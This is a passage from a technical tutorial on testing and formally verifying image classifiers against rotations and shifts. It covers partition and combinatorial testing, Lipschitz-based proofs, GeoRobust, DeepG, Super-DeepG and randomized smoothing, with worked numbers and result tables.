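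To see how much equivalence classes help, suppose that a classifier is always right from −10 to 10 degrees, which is a third of the range from −30 to 30, and wrong at 15 percent of the remaining angles. Its overall failure rate is then 10 percent. Suppose also that the tester can run only 12 tests.

| How the tester spends 12 tests | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| At random over the whole range | 72% |
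| 4 near upright, 8 tilted (proportional) | 73% |
| 6 near upright, 6 tilted | 62% |
| 8 near upright, 4 tilted | 48% |
| All 12 tilted | 86% |

Proportional sampling gains one percentage point over sampling without classes. Putting all the tests in the right class gains 14 points, and favouring the wrong class loses 24. An equal split does worse than using no classes because it takes tests away from the larger class, where the failures are.

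If both classes fail at the same rate, as is roughly the case when failing points are scattered evenly, proportional and random sampling do equally well. The 775-point grid, which has 25 combinations of horizontal and vertical shift, each tested at 31 angles, shows how the pattern of failures matters. Treating each combination as a class and drawing one random angle from each gives 25 tests. If the classifier fails at all 31 angles of one combination, these tests are certain to find a failure, while 25 random draws from the whole grid find one 64 percent of the time. If only one point fails, the chances are 3.23 percent with the classes and 3.18 percent without.

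The theorem requires random draws within each class. A tester who always picks the middle of the class loses the guarantee, because they can never find a failure elsewhere in it.

### Classes built on suspicion

Hamlet and Taylor looked for conditions under which partition testing does much better than random testing. In one set of simulations, they varied the number of classes and how homogeneous the classes were, and random testing was always at least 80 percent as effective as partition testing. When they tried classes that were unlikely to be sampled at random but had high failure rates, partition testing did clearly better.

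They conclude that finding a few classes with unusually high failure rates matters more than making many classes homogeneous. When they tested this, lowering homogeneity reduced the method's effectiveness by at most 22 percent. So homogeneity is essential for drawing conclusions from correct results, but much less important for finding failures.

They therefore suggest "suspicion testing", which concentrates on parts of a program that seem likely to fail, such as a routine that has failed before or one that a programmer feels uneasy about. For rotations and shifts, the causes discussed earlier are grounds for suspecting three kinds of input: half-pixel shifts, where bilinear blur is worst; odd shifts in a network that keeps every second value; and pictures with unusual framing. A class of odd shifts would have exposed the vanishing cat's ear in one test. A class for cars in the middle of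 the road would probably have exposed the weakness that Dreossi and colleagues found in AlexNet.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, apply the same idea to choosing test pictures. They look for kinds of scene missing from the existing test set, add pictures of them, and keep the additions that lower the measured performance. In their case studies on recognising stop signs and railway tracks, scores were lower on the enlarged sets.

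Such a score does not estimate how often the system will fail in use, because the tester chose the pictures for their difficulty. It is more dangerous to trust the system because it passes a suspicious class after developers have corrected the failures that class exposed. That result is little evidence about the rest of the space. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that one correct test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25.

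### Covering every pair of settings

Three settings with several classes each produce many combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every combination of classes for any two settings, instead of for all three. A list of tests that does this is called a covering array. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) note in *TestifAI* that the method assumes most failures depend on only a few settings at a time.

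On the 775-point grid, 155 tests are enough to cover every pair. We can number the angles from 0 to 30 and the shifts along each axis from 0 to 4. For each angle a, five tests pair each horizontal shift h with vertical shift (h + a) mod 5, the remainder after dividing h + a by 5. Together, the tests combine every angle with every horizontal and every vertical shift, and every horizontal shift with every vertical one.

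The 155 tests are well suited to finding some failures. In the formula for rotations and shifts, the column in which a detail lands depends on the angle and the horizontal shift, but not on the vertical shift. If the classifier fails whenever a cat's ear lands in a certain column, and some combination of angle and horizontal shift on the grid puts it there, the tests must find the failure.

If the failure also requires the ear to be in a certain row, it depends on all three settings. A failure at a single grid point has a one in five chance of being among the 155 tests, the same as if the tester had picked 155 points at random.

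### Predicting combinations that nobody tested

Arif and colleagues use the results of simple combinations of input alterations to predict the results of more complicated ones. In their system, TestifAI, a tester chooses several ways of altering the input, such as zoom or blur, each with six levels from 0 (no change) to 5. Three alterations make 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. TestifAI runs the 91 combinations in which at most two alterations are active and predicts the results of the other 125.

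TestifAI predicts the share of test items that the model gets right at one combination of levels. Because alterations often interact, it trains a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the individual right and wrong answers from the simpler tests. If the alterations acted independently, multiplying their separate shares would be enough. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the three alterations would give a prediction of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 for all three together.

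Arif and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 pictures, street scenes, traffic signs and pairs of written questions. They report an aggregate error under 7 percent for combinations of three and four alterations, with 60 to 80 percent fewer runs of the model. For three alterations, more than 90 percent of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured share, although that count includes the combinations used for training. The hardest region had all three alterations at level 3 or above, and TestifAI was trained on none of those combinations. The largest error in the average for that region was 10.9 points.

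That is a good result for a tester who wants to know which conditions are difficult. But none of the tests involved rotation, and the only shifts were of 20 to 100 pixels, in the street scenes. Arif and colleagues also warn that the predictions can be wrong if three alterations interact in a way that doesn't appear in pairs, and they suggest running a few three-way tests as a check.

The larger difficulty with scattered failures is that the share of pictures labeled correctly doesn't identify the failing points. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly at each of ten angles. If the same ten pictures fail every time, grid accuracy is 90 percent. If a different ten fail at each angle, every picture fails once and grid accuracy is zero. A perfect prediction of the share at each angle would be 90 percent in both cases.

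Averaging can make the share of pictures classified correctly easy to predict even when the individual failures are unpredictable. Suppose each of 1,000 pictures fails at a random tenth of its settings. At any one setting, the share will typically be within about one percentage point of 90 percent. Predicting 90 percent everywhere would look very accurate, but it would not help decide whether a particular picture fails at 1 degree.

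Predicting individual labels is a harder test. In the driving scenes described earlier, Dreossi and colleagues used neighbouring results to make predictions for new scenes. With Inception-v3, the more accurate of their two networks, the predictions were wrong for about one new scene in six.

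## Proving that no failure lies between the tested points

Random sampling can only put an upper bound on the failure rate, and test classes rely on an assumption about untested settings. A proof can rule out failures between tested settings, but it needs a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change between them.

### Margin against step

The Lipschitz constant showed earlier that every failing point has other failing points around it, and the same argument works for correct points. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the margin, in score per degree. If the margin at a tested angle tᵢ is m(tᵢ), then at any other angle t

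m(t) ≥ m(tᵢ) − L × |t − tᵢ|

On a grid with step h, every angle lies within h/2 of a tested angle tᵢ, so its margin is at least m(tᵢ) − Lh/2. If every tested margin exceeds Lh/2, the margin is positive at all angles in the range, and no failure, however narrow, lies between the grid points.

Suppose the smallest margin on the grid is 0.6 and L is 4 per degree. The condition is 0.6 > 4 × h/2, so the step h must be below 0.3 degrees. Covering −30 to 30 degrees takes 201 tests, each at the middle of an equal slice of the range. A step of 0.5 degrees would be too large, because the margin could fall by 1.0 over a quarter of a degree and reach −0.4.

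The tester can do slightly better by using the margins on both sides of a gap. If they are m₁ and m₂, the lowest value the margin could reach in between is (m₁ + m₂ − Lh)/2, so the gap is safe whenever m₁ + m₂ > Lh. The cat picture has margins of 0.8 at 0 degrees and 0.6 at 2 degrees, which add up to 1.4, so the gap would pass this test only if L were below 0.7 per degree. But the margin falls by 1.0 between 0 and 1 degree, so L is at least 1.0 per degree and the gap fails the test.

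A gap that does not meet the condition may still be free of failures, so the tester can test its midpoint and check the condition again for each half. An uneven grid makes sense because points with larger margins cover wider intervals. With L = 4, a margin of 6 covers 1.5 degrees on either side, while a margin of 0.01 covers only 0.0025 degrees.

This argument assumes that the margin changes continuously. Under nearest-neighbour interpolation the margin jumps, so no finite L exists and the tester has to list the distinct images instead.

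### The cost of three settings

With rotation and shifts together, the tester divides the parameter space into boxes and tests the centre of each. If a box has sides h_θ, h_x and h_y, and the margin has a separate constant for each setting, the box is safe when

m(centre) > (L_θh_θ + L_xh_x + L_yh_y) / 2

If the constants are 4 per degree and 4 per pixel and the smallest margin is again 0.6, the three products of constant and side length must add up to less than 1.2. The number of boxes is lowest when each product is 0.4, which makes the sides just under 0.1 degrees and 0.1 pixels. For the CIFAR-10 ranges that Engstrom and colleagues used, this requires about 600 × 60 × 60 = 2,160,000 tests per picture, compared with about 200 for rotation alone. At the speed that Pei and colleagues measured for VGG-19, testing one picture would take three and a half hours. Halving the smallest margin multiplies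 the number of tests by eight.

Finding L is harder still. Slopes measured between tested points show only that L is at least that large, but the proof needs an upper limit on L. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* that computing a network's smallest valid constant exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large network. A cruder method multiplies together upper limits on how much each layer can stretch its input, but any overestimates multiply too. If the limit for each of five layers is twice as large as necessary, the limit on L is 32 times too large, and a test with three settings needs 32³ = 32,768 times as many boxes.

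### How GeoRobust searches for the smallest margin

Wang and colleagues built a tool called GeoRobust that doesn't need to know L. It adapts DIRECT, an optimisation method from 1993, to search for the setting with the smallest margin:

1. Treat the whole parameter space as one box and test its centre, which is the original picture.
2. Along each of the box's longest sides, test two more points, a third of the side away from the centre in either direction.
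3. Cut the box into thirds along those sides, so that each tested point becomes the centre of a smaller box. The points with the lowest margins get the largest of the new boxes, which leaves more room to explore around them.
4. Choose the boxes to cut next, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out or the chosen boxes reach a minimum size.

Step 4 tries every possible constant K. For a given K, the lowest margin a box could contain is the margin at its centre minus K times half its longest side. A box qualifies if, for at least one K, this value is the lowest of any box and more than negligibly below the lowest margin found so far.

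| Box | Margin at centre | Half its width | Lowest possible margin, K = 0.1 | Lowest possible margin, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1° | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 3.0 | 9° | 2.1 | −6 |
| C | 3.5 | 3° | 3.2 | 0.5 |

In this hypothetical example, box A qualifies for every K up to 0.25 and box B for every K from 0.25 upwards, so GeoRobust cuts both. Box C never qualifies, because B is larger and looks weaker. The rule thus divides the search between regions that already look weak and regions that GeoRobust has not examined closely. GeoRobust also loosens the rule to select several boxes of the same size in one round, since a graphics card tests a batch of images almost as quickly as a single one.

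### A theorem about the search and an estimate in the report

Wang and colleagues prove that the search converges. After T rounds with n settings, the lowest margin found is above the true lowest margin by less than

K × (T + 1)^(−1/n)

where K is now the true Lipschitz constant, after rescaling each setting's range to length 1. With the constants in the three-setting example, K is 4 × 60 + 4 × 6 + 4 × 6 = 288. After 150 rounds, the limit on the gap is 54, far larger than any of the margins in these examples. Bringing it down to 0.6 would take about 110 million rounds. So the theorem establishes that the search succeeds eventually, but it says little about a search that stops after a few seconds.

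The figure that GeoRobust reports for each picture is a different one:

estimated lowest margin = m(c) − K̂ × s

Here c is the centre of the box with the lowest margin so far, s is half the sum of that box's sides, and K̂ is the steepest slope measured between tested points. A picture counts as verified if the result is positive. But K̂ can't exceed the true constant and will usually be smaller. Wang and colleagues also require the chosen box to contain the true minimum.

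A narrow failure can break both assumptions. Suppose a picture's margin is about 5 at nearly every angle from −27 to 27 degrees but drops below zero between 0.8 and 1.25 degrees. Cutting the range into thirds four times gives 81 evenly spaced tests, 0.67 degrees apart. Two of them fall at 0.67 and 1.33 degrees, on either side of the failure. If the lowest measured margin is 4.4 and the steepest measured slope is 0.3 per degree, the estimate is 4.4 − 0.3 × 0.33 = 4.3, and the picture counts as verified. The true constant is more than 50 per degree, because the margin climbs from zero to nearly 5 between 1.25 and 1.33 degrees. With that value, the margin-and-step condition would have rejected the grid.

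### GeoRobust compared with grid search

When only the angle varied, GeoRobust gave the same accuracy as a grid search with 2,000 tests per picture. On CIFAR-10, both gave 74.8 percent for rotations of up to 10 degrees and 66.4 percent for up to 30 degrees. On MNIST, both gave 98.2 percent for up to 50 degrees.

This is better evidence about narrow failures than it may seem. GeoRobust stopped dividing the range when a box reached 1/243 of it, and it used 244 tests per picture on average, so it must have tested nearly every box of that size. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, the boxes were a quarter of a degree wide, while the 2,000-point grid had a step of 0.03 degrees. The finer grid did not lower the accuracy any further, which suggests that few of these pictures failed only within gaps narrower than a quarter of a degree. However, the networks came from *TSS*, which trained them for such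 transformations.

The tests become sparse when more settings vary. Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that correctly labelled 74 percent of the original ImageNet pictures. They allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and size changes of up to 10 percent.

| Settings varied | GeoRobust | Random draws | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 58% (667 tests, 2.4 s) | 58% (2,000 tests, 4.8 s) | 58% (2,000 tests, 4.7 s) |
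| Rotation and shifts | 46% (1,187 tests, 4.1 s) | 51% (6,000 tests, 14.4 s) | 49% (10,000 tests, 29.3 s) |
| Rotation, shifts and size | 46% (1,295 tests, 4.5 s) | 49% (8,000 tests, 19.1 s) | 46% (100,000 tests, 251 s) |

GeoRobust matched the result of a 100,000-point grid with about 1 percent of the tests, so it is an efficient way to find failures. For rotation and shifts, its result was 3 points lower than the grid's. It may have found failures that the grid missed, or it may have withheld the label "verified" from pictures with no known failure because their estimates were negative.

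Spread evenly, 1,187 tests would allow between ten and eleven values per setting, about 4 degrees and 4 pixels apart. The search concentrates on weak areas, so it tests the rest of the space even more sparsely. Both the search and the slope estimate could easily miss a failure one degree wide in an otherwise safe area.

### Eighteen ImageNet models

Wang and colleagues then ran GeoRobust on 18 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, varying all the settings together. Each image took 3 to 11 seconds. The table shows a selection of the results. BEiT, ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

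| Model | Correct on originals | No failure found | Verified by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 73.6% | 28.2% | 24.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.4% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Swin | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| Large ViT | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% |
| Large BEiT | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

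GeoRobust produces the misclassified image for each failure counted in the second column, so these failures are real. Even the best model failed under some transformation on about a quarter of the pictures it originally classified correctly. The difference between the last two columns is the share of undecided pictures, which exceeds 20 percentage points for ResNet-50 and Swin.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust and that adding layers helps more than widening them, but the evidence for depth is weaker than that conclusion suggests. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 have almost the same share of pictures without a known failure, and the gain from 50 to 101 layers appears only in the estimated column. ResNet-50's 31 percent is also far below the 46 percent in the earlier comparison, which used the same design and ranges. The accuracy on the original pictures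 suggests, however, that the weights or the pictures differed between the two comparisons.

A later search method from Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, has a similar weakness. It reduces the search to one dimension by following a Hilbert curve, a single winding line through the parameter space. A short step along the line can still cross a fair distance in the original space, so the limit on the change in the margin depends on a root of the step length instead of the length itself. The method estimates the constant in that limit during the search. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a search can settle on the wrong minimum and validate a picture that fails. They identify conditions that exclude this, and found no incorrect result on a large set of benchmarks. They applied the method to networks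 as large as ResNet-152, to vision transformers and to video classifiers.

### Limits on every pixel

A different approach applies the Lipschitz argument to the pixels instead of the network. The formula for a rotated pixel is known exactly, so a tool can calculate how fast the pixel's value can change. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method in a tool called DeepG.

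For each pixel, DeepG looks for two straight lines that enclose its value over a range of angles. In one of their examples, they sample a pixel at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians and get values of 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44, where 1 is full brightness. The best line below these five points is

1.07 − 0.90 × angle

This line may be too high beyond the last sample, because the value is falling steeply there and the range continues to 0.785 radians (45 degrees). DeepG uses the Lipschitz constant to search for the largest amount by which the line could exceed the true value. Here the search gives 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so lowering the line by 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.90 × angle, makes it a valid lower limit at every angle in the range, including unsampled ones. DeepG finds an upper line in the same way.

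A network verifier then calculates, layer by layer, which values the network can produce from any image within these limits. If the true class always scores highest, no angle in the range makes the network misclassify the picture.

Sloping lines help because they relate each pixel's brightness to the same angle. Suppose that over some range of angles one pixel brightens from 0 to 1 while another darkens from 1 to 0 at the same rate, so their sum is always 1. A verifier that uses only the range 0 to 1 for each pixel has to allow for any sum from 0 to 2, but one that uses both lines gets exactly 1.

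The limits still allow many images that no rotation would produce, so the proof can fail even when the network classifies the picture correctly at every angle. GeoRobust has the opposite weakness.

Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, reduce this slack by bounding each pixel's value with two lines below and two above. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, this raised the share of verified digits from 20 to 48 percent, taking about 17 minutes per digit on average. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on another network, DeepG had verified 87.8 percent of the correctly classified digits. Batten and colleagues raised this to 90.8 percent with single lines and a more exact verifier. Adding the extra lines raised it to 92.9 percent, a smaller gain than the verifier's,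 and took 28 seconds per digit.

### Faster proofs on finer pieces

Splitting the range turns out to matter more than refining the lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, replaced DeepG's step-by-step search with a fixed grid that a graphics card can process all at once. In each cell, their tool, Super-DeepG, takes the distance between the line and the pixel value at the centre and subtracts the Lipschitz constant times half the width. This is the margin-and-step rule again, with pixel values in place of scores. With a constant of 29 per radian, a one-degree piece (0.017 radians) and a tolerance of 0.001, the number of cells is

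29 × 0.017 / (2 × 0.001) ≈ 247

The table shows results for the first 100 test pictures of each collection. TinyImageNet consists of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Pictures and range | Correct on originals | Proved | DeepG, time per picture | Super-DeepG, time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.4 s |
| MNIST, shifts up to 1 pixel | 99% | 98% | 461 s | 1.3 s |
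| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 s | 1.9 s |
| TinyImageNet, rotation up to 5° | 59% | 18% | too slow to run | 3.7 s |

Part of the speed-up comes from running on a graphics card, which DeepG can't use. With pieces 6 degrees wide instead of 1, the share for MNIST rotations fell from 98 to 86 percent.

In the first row, the network recognised 98 unrotated digits, and the proof shows that no rotation between −30 and 30 degrees causes it to misclassify any of them. Scattered failures are therefore not inevitable, at least for a small network trained to withstand attacks on pixel values. On CIFAR-10, nine pictures that were classified correctly before rotation remain unproved, and each may or may not have a failing angle.

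Training a network for this kind of proof allows a simpler verifier. Cohen and colleagues compared Super-DeepG with FGV, a tool that uses much looser limits but splits the range into very small pieces. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for such proofs, FGV verified 63 percent of pictures for rotations of up to 10 degrees, taking about a second per picture with 100,000 pieces. On the network in the table, it never verified more than 23 percent, however small the pieces.

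### Turning the camera instead of the picture

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the pixel limits from flat rotations to camera movements. When a camera moves past a flat object, such as a road sign, a known formula gives the new view from the old one. If the camera turns without changing its position, the formula holds for any scene.

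They did not split the range, and the share of verified MNIST digits fell as the sideways turn grew, from 76 percent at 1 degree to 25 percent at 5 degrees and zero at 10. Much of that decline could come from looser limits, so the zero doesn't mean that every digit fails. Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy is to split the range.

They also tried the proof on a network that judges whether a runway is visible from an approaching aircraft. It succeeded for 16 percent of the pictures when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1 percent when the camera rotated by up to 1 degree.

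### Smoothing the classifier first

Randomized smoothing avoids the need to know the constant by replacing the classifier with one that adds random noise to many copies of the picture, runs the original network on each, and returns the most common label. Because the new classifier averages over many copies, its output can't change abruptly.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common label has probability at least p_A, and the runner-up has probability at most p_B. The smoothed label then stays the same for every image within a distance of

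R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 1.16.

Smoothing over random angles instead of pixel noise works well only if two transformations in a row equal a single one of the same kind. Two brightness changes do, but two 10-degree rotations blur the picture twice, so the result differs from one 20-degree rotation. For rotation, *TSS* therefore samples many angles and calculates an upper limit on how far, in pixel values, any image in between can be from the nearest sampled one. If the smoothed label is correct at every sampled angle, and R is always larger than that limit, the label is correct throughout the range. R takes the place of the margin, and the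 distance limit takes the place of L × h/2.

This method scales to larger networks because it uses only their outputs. *TSS* proved that 30.4 percent of ImageNet pictures were classified correctly under all rotations of up to 30 degrees. Wang and colleagues report that the method proved 70.6 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correct for rotations of up to 10 degrees and 63.6 percent for up to 30, and that it took 1,201 seconds per ImageNet picture. The ImageNet classifier labelled only 46.2 percent of unrotated pictures correctly, compared with 76 percent for the standard network that Engstrom and colleagues tested.

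The probabilities p_A and p_B are estimates from a finite number of noisy copies, so the result holds with a chosen level of confidence instead of certainty. The proof also covers only the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't apply to a product that runs the original network once per picture because running it on many noisy copies would be too slow.

### The scope of a proof

| Method | Classifier covered | Basis for the untested settings |
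|---|---|---|
| Margin and step | Original | Certain, if L is a true upper limit |
| GeoRobust | Original | Estimated slopes, can miss a narrow failure |
| DeepG, Super-DeepG and piecewise lines | Original | Certain, within the range and rules used |
| *TSS* | Smoothed | Holds with a chosen level of confidence |

Even the strictest of these proofs covers only one picture and one set of network weights, so the tester has to run it again after retraining. A certified accuracy of 65 percent describes the test pictures and is only a statistical forecast for a new picture from the camera. A system could run the proof on each new picture, but without the true label it could prove only that the prediction stays the same over the range, not that it is right.

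The proof also holds only for the interpolation and border rules it assumes. When Durand and colleagues replaced black borders with mirrored ones, the share of CIFAR-10 images verified for sideways turns of up to 2.5 degrees rose from 34 to 42 percent. If the software rounds each rotated pixel to a whole brightness level, the network receives slightly different images from those in the proof. Widening every pixel's limits by half a level, about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, would account for the rounding.

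A proof for rotation alone also does not cover the same rotation combined with a half-pixel shift. The Super-DeepG figures cover rotations and shifts separately. Its MNIST proofs used pieces of 1 degree for rotation and 0.2 pixels for shifts. At those sizes, covering every combination of rotations up to 30 degrees and horizontal and vertical shifts up to 3 pixels, in either direction, would take 60 × 30 × 30 = 54,000 pieces per digit, compared with 60 for rotation alone.
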